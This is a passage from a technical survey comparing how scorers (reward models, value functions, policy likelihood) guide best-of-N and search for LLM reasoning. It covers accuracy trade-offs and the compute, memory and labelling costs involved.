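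The results depended on how often the policy solved a problem unaided. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two-fifths, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest fifth neither method made much progress. Search has little to gain when most samples are already correct and can still amplify the scorer's mistakes, but when correct samples are rare it can make them more common. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-N's accuracy while using a quarter of its budget, not counting the computation needed to estimate difficulty.

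The policy in this experiment is old, but a newer one has shown the same pattern. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model released with it. Tree search did not beat best-of-N, even though it used more compute. The reward model's scores were poor estimates of value and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Joo and Klabjan's proof instead assumes that errors shrink as the answer gets closer, though risks multiply across steps in either case.

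### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. They compared b independent samples with a beam search that produced b finished solutions. At each step the search chose b partial solutions from 8b candidates, so it generated far more text than independent sampling did.

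They tested two policies, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each with two scorers, an OVM trained on the policy's own outcomes and a process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points. "Unseen" means that training left out problems of that level.

| Difficulty level | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
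|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, unseen | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, unseen | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search beat repeated sampling at every level when it finished one solution, but did worse at every level when it finished 32. With the OVM on MATH, repeated sampling overtook search at four solutions. With the process reward model on GSM8K, search did not fall behind until 16.

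The OVM lost less coverage than the process reward model at every level of MATH, as we would expect if training on the policy's own outcomes reduces errors. But on GSM8K the OVM lost more, about 10 points compared with 5. Yu, Li and Wang also found missing and noisy labels in the Math-Shepherd data, so we can learn little about the two kinds of training from this comparison.

These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that search helps most on harder problems, but much of the difference comes from what the two experiments measured. Snell, Lee and colleagues graded one chosen answer, while coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right. Solutions from a beam search often share their opening steps, which lowers coverage even if the search makes correct solutions more common. Coverage is the right measure when a program can check every solution, as with formal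 proofs. For ordinary questions, a system must still choose one answer, and a search with lower coverage could lead to more correct choices.

Yu, Li and Wang then examined failures of OVM-guided searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. They called a partial solution valid if the policy completed it correctly in at least one of 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the OVM at some step discarded every valid partial solution among the candidates. In the rest, the policy wrote no valid candidate at some step. This division is approximate, because a partial solution that the policy has a 5% chance of completing correctly would pass the 16-attempt test only 56% of the time.

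As the number of candidate first steps rose to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the share of problems for which the scorer kept a valid one barely rose, levelled off or fell. The OVM most often discarded every valid candidate when few were valid.

### Relying less on the score

One remedy is to choose partial solutions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to survive. Yu, Li and Wang gave each candidate a probability proportional to e^(score/T), where a higher temperature T makes the choice more random. The table shows how much more often each method kept at least one valid candidate than the OVM's own top eight did, in percentage points:

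| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, T = 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random choice, T = 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Score of one completed rollout | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

At T = 10, a candidate with a score of 0.9 is only 8% more likely to be chosen than one with a score of 0.1, so the choice is nearly random. Yet it kept a valid candidate more often than taking the eight highest-scoring candidates did. This suggests that the top eight were often similar to each other and wrong together. The value function could still be useful, because a search also needs to concentrate on promising paths, and the test measured only whether one valid path survived each step.

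For the last row, the policy completed each partial solution once and the same OVM scored the completed solution. Using this score alone worked better than averaging it with the partial solution's score, so the OVM was more useful on finished text, even when that text came from a single random completion.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy addresses similar candidates directly. If the scorer overrates one partial solution, it probably overrates others like it. Their search therefore chooses the set with the highest total score minus a penalty:

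sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs in the set)

The pairs include each candidate with itself, at a similarity of 1, and each pair of different candidates counts twice. Suppose two nearly identical candidates score 0.80 and 0.79, a completely different one scores 0.70, and B is 0.5. The two similar candidates get 1.59 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.59. The first and third get 1.50 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.79, so the search keeps those. The penalty is the largest total error that the set could have if errors vary smoothly between similar texts. Without retraining, this rule improved ordinary guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

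Search can reduce quality even when the value function is exact, so a fall in quality doesn't prove that the search exploited errors in the value function. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples in which beam search does worse than a sampling method despite exact values. In the two-branch example from Q♯, the left branch always earns 0.1, while the right earns 1 with probability 0.05 under the reference model, so the exact values are 0.10 and 0.05. A search that keeps the branch with the higher value earns 0.1. If the reference model takes each branch half the time, sampling complete responses in proportion to their probability times their reward earns 0.4 on average.

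### The KL term inside the search score

The tree search by Liu and colleagues has another safeguard, inherited from PPO. When it updates the Q-value of a token, it includes that token's KL penalty:

Q(s, a) = V̄(s′) − β ln [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

This calculation leaves out discounting and any final reward. Suppose β is 0.15, the value used in the sentiment experiment, and PPO has raised one token's probability from 0.02 to 0.60. The token's KL penalty is 0.15 × ln 30 = 0.51. If the text after it has a value of 0.9, its Q-value is 0.39. A second token's probability hasn't changed, so it has no penalty. If the text after it has a value of 0.6, its Q-value is also 0.6, and it ranks above the first token. Without the KL penalty, the first token would rank higher.

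A large rise in a token's probability can mean that PPO found either a better continuation or a weakness in the reward model. The critic learned from the same rewards, so it is likely to share the weakness. With the penalty, such a token needs a higher value before the search follows it, which is why Liu and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty increases the risk of reward hacking.

Developers sometimes have to drop the term anyway, because the reference model is unavailable or because training rescaled the rewards or changed β in ways that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues had to leave it out for their chatbot because of rescaled rewards and a changing β, but not for the sentiment task. They did not run the same task with and without the term, so the size of the extra risk is unknown. Some regularisation remains without it, because the critic's values already include the expected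 penalties for later tokens.

The term also barely penalises a token to which both the policy and the reference model assign very low probability, even if the critic's estimate for it is far too high, because it compares those two models with each other rather than the search with the policy. Only two other parts of the search discourage such tokens: the exploration bonus, which is proportional to the policy's probability, and the rule that limits the search to the policy's most probable tokens.

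### Policy scores as a guide for search

A policy's likelihood doesn't come from a reward model, but it can still mislead a search. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (2025) treats a fine-tuned model's token scores as Q-values and argues that beam search amplifies their errors because it keeps the candidates with the highest estimates.

Dalal and colleagues tested this kind of search on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic. A beam search of width k generated k continuations of each of its k partial solutions and kept the best k of these k² candidates, so a width of 1 involved no selection. One version ranked the candidates by perplexity under the policy, and the other used a 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd model, which estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer.

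| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Math-Shepherd, width 1 | Math-Shepherd, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The value-type score helped all three policies, while perplexity helped none. The two declines under perplexity are uncertain, with standard errors of about three points at width 4. The widest search had only 16 candidates per step, so Math-Shepherd's good results don't show that it would still help with hundreds.

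Dalal and colleagues explain the difference by the scorers' noise. Suppose only one of n candidates is correct, its true quality is Δ higher than the others', and every score has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from luck. This cancels the correct candidate's lead when

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

The threshold is about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 16 if Δ is 2.33σ and 91 if Δ is 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool. Even past the threshold, the highest-scoring candidate in this model is more likely to be correct than one picked at random, so passing it doesn't by itself make search harmful. The declines for Llama and Mistral, if real, would need another explanation, such as perplexity systematically favouring worse steps.

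### Overoptimisation without a reward model

A policy trained with DPO can also get worse as it moves away from its reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

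As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, it peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the win rates followed a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model:

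d(α − β ln d)

In this formula β is a fitted constant, not the KL weight.

One cause is that preference data doesn't cover most responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data compares the first two twice, with each preferred once. DPO's loss is lowest when the probabilities of those two have changed by the same factor from the reference model. A policy can achieve this by dividing its probability between them, but also by giving nearly all of it to the third response, which was in neither comparison.

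This affects a policy that writes responses more directly than a selector that ranks them. A trained policy can start to produce the unjudged response often, whereas a selector can choose it only if the model generating the candidates writes it, which may be rare at small N and becomes more likely as N grows. The falling win rates therefore aren't evidence that best-of-N with the implicit reward would also decline, and they don't measure how well a policy ranks responses. Within each model size, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and the policy's win rate.

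Response length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in the smaller models and in those kept close to the reference model. A best-of-N program that scores responses with these models' implicit rewards could end up choosing mainly by length.

### Confidence scores with many candidates

Tests of confidence scores rarely go beyond 64 candidates. In the LiveBench-Math test by Kang and colleagues, self-certainty was the only measure that kept giving better results as the number of candidates rose to 64.

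Even self-certainty's gains can be small. Kang and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter R1 model on mid-level MATH problems. As the number of candidates grew from 4 to 64, accuracy when choosing by self-certainty did not collapse, but it rose only from 83.3% to 84.1%, while majority-vote accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.6%.

Plain likelihood did much worse in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026), which selected from 40 responses by Qwen 2.5 3B. On GSM8K, total and average log-probability both gave about 43% accuracy, compared with about 90% for most versions of the paper's own consensus-based score. These figures are for a single N, so they don't show whether likelihood got worse as candidates were added or was already a poor selector with few.

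## What does each kind of score cost to train and to run?

A selector can require labels, training compute, memory, and computation for every response it scores. It may need little of one and a lot of another. For example, a PPO critic needs no labels of its own but uses a lot of memory. A small head on an existing network is quick to train but can take a lot of computation to run.

### Labels

Scalar reward models usually need preference pairs, often in large numbers. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million pairs. At one pair a minute, labelling them all by hand would take about 200 people a year of full-time work, so AI models usually supply many of the labels in collections this large.

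Choosing the pairs carefully can reduce the number needed. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask annotators only about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For each pair, their method estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error, then requests a label for the pair with the highest

margin of error − |estimated difference|

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 and a margin of 1.5, and another has a difference of 0.1 and a margin of 0.6. Subtracting the difference from the margin gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so the annotator sees the second. A common alternative picks the pair with the widest margin, which here is the first, even though its winner is already clear.

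Zhao and Jun tested the method on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, obtaining labels in batches of 50. The resulting reward models were more accurate on new pairs than models trained on pairs chosen in five other ways. They also picked better responses from sets of eight, as judged by two larger reward models, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

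If a program can check the answers, labeling outcomes to train a value function takes computation instead of human time. For *Value-Guided Search*, Wang and colleagues generated 56 rollouts per problem, four from each of 14 solutions. After they dropped the roughly 10% of problems for which every rollout failed, they had 45,000 problems, 2.5 million completions and over 30 billion tokens. Estimating a value at every step would have taken far more text, because a solution with 200 steps and eight completions per step would need 1,600 completions instead of four.

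A PPO critic learns from the rewards PPO already collects. Likelihood and self-certainty need no labels, but a DPO model's implicit reward needs the same kind of preference pairs as a reward model.

### Training a whole network or only a head

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses the rule of thumb that a network with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to process one token in a forward pass. Training also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, for a total of about 6P per token.

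Wang and colleagues' value model has 1.5 billion parameters and made five passes over 35.7 billion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 5 × 35.7 × 10⁹ = 1.6 × 10²¹ operations

This took 24 hours on 128 H100 processors. By the same rule, writing the completions took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 3% as many. That figure excludes the computation for the solutions the completions started from, some of which came from a 32-billion-parameter model.

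The Bradley-Terry model in the same experiment processed about a tenth as many responses, and processed each one once instead of five times. If the responses were similar in length, it needed about a fiftieth of the computation, or about half an hour on the same processors.

A developer can save most of the training computation by freezing the network (the backbone) and training only a new head. The backbone processes each response once, and the head trains on the stored hidden states. The hidden state in Wang and colleagues' model has 1,536 numbers, so a linear head would have 1,536 weights, compared with 1.5 billion in the whole network. Zhao and Jun trained only a head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which makes it practical to refit the reward model after each batch of labels. They froze the backbone mainly to match the assumptions of their theory, and did not compare the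 result with a fully fine-tuned model.

Agnihotri and Kapoor provide a rough comparison. They trained a new head on the frozen hidden states of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared its Brier scores (lower is better) with those of the Skywork model:

| Benchmark | Labels used | New head on frozen 27B model | Skywork 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 1,600 | 0.198 | 0.210 |
| JudgeBench | 400 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
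| RM-Bench | 1,600 | 0.186 | 0.078 |
| RewardBench 2 | 400 | 0.191 | 0.153 |

The new head was slightly better on the first two benchmarks, which test whether answers are correct. It was clearly worse on the last two, which contain preferred and rejected responses like those Skywork was trained on. The comparison favours the new head because it has a larger backbone and all the head's weights were learned from the labels, while only two scaling constants were fitted to them for Skywork.

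The frozen model also takes more than three times as much compute to run, because its backbone is larger. Almost none of this extra compute is needed if the backbone is the generator itself, which has already computed the hidden states while writing the response. The aligned critic described earlier reuses the policy's computation in this way.

### Memory and the cost of a critic

Training a network takes much more memory than running it. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that the value network for a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB during PPO, or 16 bytes per parameter. The weights alone would take about 14 GB at the usual 2 bytes each. Most of the rest holds gradients and the optimiser's records of past gradients. The policy needs about the same amount, so adding a value network roughly doubles the memory.

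VinePPO's extra rollouts take time instead of memory. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each training step took up to twice as long as in PPO, and with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, up to five times as long. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds the time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller. Using more rollouts per prefix made each step slower but shortened training overall.

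VinePPO leaves no value network to use after training. Suppose a program has written 500 tokens of a 1,000-token solution and wants to compare four possible next steps using nine rollouts each. It would write 36 completions of about 500 tokens, or about 18,000 tokens for one choice. A critic would only need to read the four steps.

The extra compute needed to train a critic therefore depends on how the developer trains the policy. PPO already trains a critic, so a developer who uses PPO anyway only has to keep it, which takes about 14 GB of storage for a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO trains no critic, so a developer who uses it has to train a value function separately, perhaps on the solutions that GRPO has already labelled, as RL^V does for its verifier. A critic kept from PPO may also be a poor selector, as Liu and colleagues found on finished text.

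A separately trained value function also becomes outdated as policies improve. Wang and colleagues recommend training new value models on completions from stronger policies. Generating the same number of tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, nine times as many as with the 1.5-billion-parameter model but a quarter of what training the value model took.

### Scoring the next token

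A value function that guides every token has to compare many continuations. Deng and Raffel's program adds a reward score to the log-probability of each of the policy's k most probable next tokens. Their scorer has a V head, which outputs one number for the text it has read, so it must evaluate each candidate separately. With k = 20, it processes 20 tokens for every token the policy writes. It stores its calculations for the text the candidates share. Otherwise it would reread the whole text for each candidate, or about 20,000 tokens for a single choice near the end of a 1,000-token response.

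The overhead depends on the relative size of the two models. GPT-2 Small, the scorer, needs about 3.4 billion operations to evaluate 20 tokens. The table adds this to the cost of writing one token with each generator:

| Generator | Operations to write one token | Total cost relative to no scorer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.4 billion | 3.4 times |
| LLaMA 7B | 12.9 billion | 1.26 times |
| LLaMA 65B | 128.9 billion | 1.03 times |

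Token-level scoring takes a lot of compute when the scorer is large, even if the generator is large too. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, evaluating 20 candidates would take 5.3 times as much compute in total as plain generation. A very small scorer, however, can be a poor match for the generator. GPT-2 Small divides text into different tokens from LLaMA, and Deng and Raffel suspect that this distorted its scores. They recommend using a small model from the generator's family.

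A Q head scores all possible next tokens at once, much as a language model gives each one a probability. It processes one new token per step, regardless of k. In the example with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters, a Q head would therefore add only 21% to the compute needed for generation.

The saving limits which scores the network can represent, as Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, explain. With a V head, each candidate token passes through every layer together with the text before it. Their Q head instead combines the hidden state h of the text so far with a fixed vector e(a) for each token a:

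Q(s, a) = h(s) · w + h(s) · We(a)

Here w is a learned vector and W a learned matrix. The first term scores the existing text, and the second estimates how token a changes that score. In a table of these scores with one row per text and one column per token, every row is a mixture of at most d patterns, where d is the size of the hidden state. Suppose only one last name may follow each of 5,000 first names, and no two first names share a last name. The correct table has 5,000 independent patterns, so a Q head with a hidden state of 768 numbers can't reproduce it exactly.

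Toxicity and sentiment needed far less flexibility. The scores from Deng and Raffel's V head had fewer independent patterns than its hidden state has dimensions. Troshin and colleagues trained a Q head to copy those scores. At the same level of fluency, it reduced toxicity about as well as the V head and controlled sentiment slightly better. A Q head trained directly on the labels did slightly worse, so the best results required training a V head first. Judging a proof step may depend more on the exact combination of tokens. Troshin and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on language tasks in which V heads did better.

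Tree search takes even more computation. In Liu and colleagues' method, each simulation runs the policy once and the critic once, so using S simulations per token takes about 2S times as much computation as plain decoding if the two networks are the same size. With S = 50, that is about 100 times as much. Writing 50 responses and running the critic on them takes about the same number of operations, which makes Liu and colleagues' comparison with best-of-50 fair. But the 50 responses can be written in parallel, while each simulation depends on the results of the one before, so a 20-token continuation requires 1,000 simulations in sequence.

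### Operations for 64 responses

For finished responses, the cost is easier to calculate. Suppose a program writes 64 responses of 1,000 tokens each and scores all of them. That is 64,000 tokens, so the rule of 2P operations per token gives:

- 7-billion-parameter generator: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 64,000 = 9.0 × 10¹⁴
- 7-billion-parameter scorer: 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 64,000 = 9.0 × 10¹⁴
- 1.5-billion-parameter scorer: 2 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 64,000 = 1.9 × 10¹⁴

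The rule leaves out the prompt and the computation needed to attend to earlier tokens. Attention adds at most about 2% at this length for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to Deng and Raffel's fuller formula.

A scorer as large as the generator doubles the number of operations, and the smaller one adds 21%. With the same total computation, the program could instead take a majority vote over 128 responses in the first case or about 78 in the second. A scorer is worth running only if it does better than that vote.

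In a widely used system, generating and scoring responses soon takes more total compute than training the scorer. Training Wang and colleagues' value model took as many operations as using a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to write and score 64 responses to each of about 1.5 million prompts.

Computing the policy's likelihood adds almost nothing to these totals, but an implicit reward also requires the reference model to process every response. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes another 9.0 × 10¹⁴ operations. If a different model wrote the responses, the trained policy has to process them too, which doubles the added computation to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations.

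### Does scoring add less than 1%?

Wang and colleagues state that scoring takes far less than 1% of the computation used for generation. Their appendix considers a response of 16,384 tokens, written in four blocks by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored by a value model of the same size:

- Writing: 2 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 16,384 = 4.9 × 10¹³ operations
- Scoring: 2 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 4 = 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations

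Scoring takes as many operations as writing because the value model has to process all 16,384 tokens. To compute the hidden state at the last token of a block, it has to process all the earlier tokens too. The second line counts only one token per block, four in total, so scoring appears to add only 0.024%, and the appendix underestimates the operations needed for scoring by a factor of 4,096.

Even this corrected figure holds only if the value model stores its calculations between blocks. If it started from the beginning for each block, it would process 4,096, then 8,192, then 12,288, then 16,384 tokens, and scoring would take 2.5 times as many operations as writing.

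Scoring adds proportionally less computation when the generator is larger. The same value model adds 21% with a 7-billion-parameter generator and 11% with a 14-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter process reward models in the experiment were much larger than the smallest generator, and scoring its responses took 4.7 times as many operations as generating them.

The error makes the search look more efficient than it was. Search shortened the average response, which would have saved 12% of operations if scoring required no computation. When we include the reading done for scoring, search used roughly 75% more operations than a majority vote with the same number of responses. The search may still have been worthwhile for its higher accuracy, but a fair comparison would give the majority vote nearly twice as many responses.

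### Reading is faster than writing

The overhead is usually smaller in time than in operations. A network can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, but it has to generate them one at a time. Reading a response therefore makes better use of the processor than generating it, even though both take the same number of operations per token.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's training runs show how large this difference can be. Their 26-billion-parameter scorer read each answer twice, with the options in both orders, while the policy that wrote the answers had 1.7 billion parameters. Scoring therefore took about 31 times as many operations as writing. Yet on the same type of processor as the policy, scoring 256 answers took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step. To match the scorer's speed per operation, the policy would have needed to write all 256 answers in under five seconds.

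Training took longer with more detailed scores. On hard problems, a training step took about 4 minutes when a program checked answers against a key, about 8 minutes when the scorer also looked for the first error in each failed attempt, and 13.5 minutes when it judged both the final answer and the steps of every attempt.

Judges that write their reasoning lose much of the speed advantage, because they also have to generate text. Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that writing 8 to 32 critiques per answer would require roughly 10 to 100 times as much decoding.

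### Costs side by side

The table assumes a 7-billion-parameter generator and 64 finished responses of 1,000 tokens each. The memory figures include only the weights of the extra network, at 2 bytes per parameter.

| Score | Labels | Training | Extra memory to run | Extra operations to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Preference pairs (26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2) or right-or-wrong labels | Full fine-tuning, or only a head on a frozen backbone | 14 GB for 7B, 3 GB for 1.5B | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ for 7B, 1.9 × 10¹⁴ for 1.5B |
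| Value function: PPO critic | None beyond PPO's own rewards | Included in PPO, but needs 112 GB for 7B | 14 GB for 7B | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ for 7B |
| Value function: trained separately | Outcomes of rollouts (2.5 million in *Value-Guided Search*) | 128 H100s for 24 hours for 1.5B | 3 GB for 1.5B | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ for 1.5B |
| Policy score: likelihood or self-certainty | None | None | None | Almost none |
| Policy score: implicit reward | Preference pairs | DPO training of the policy | 14 GB for the 7B reference model | 9.0 × 10¹⁴, or 1.8 × 10¹⁵ if another model wrote the responses |
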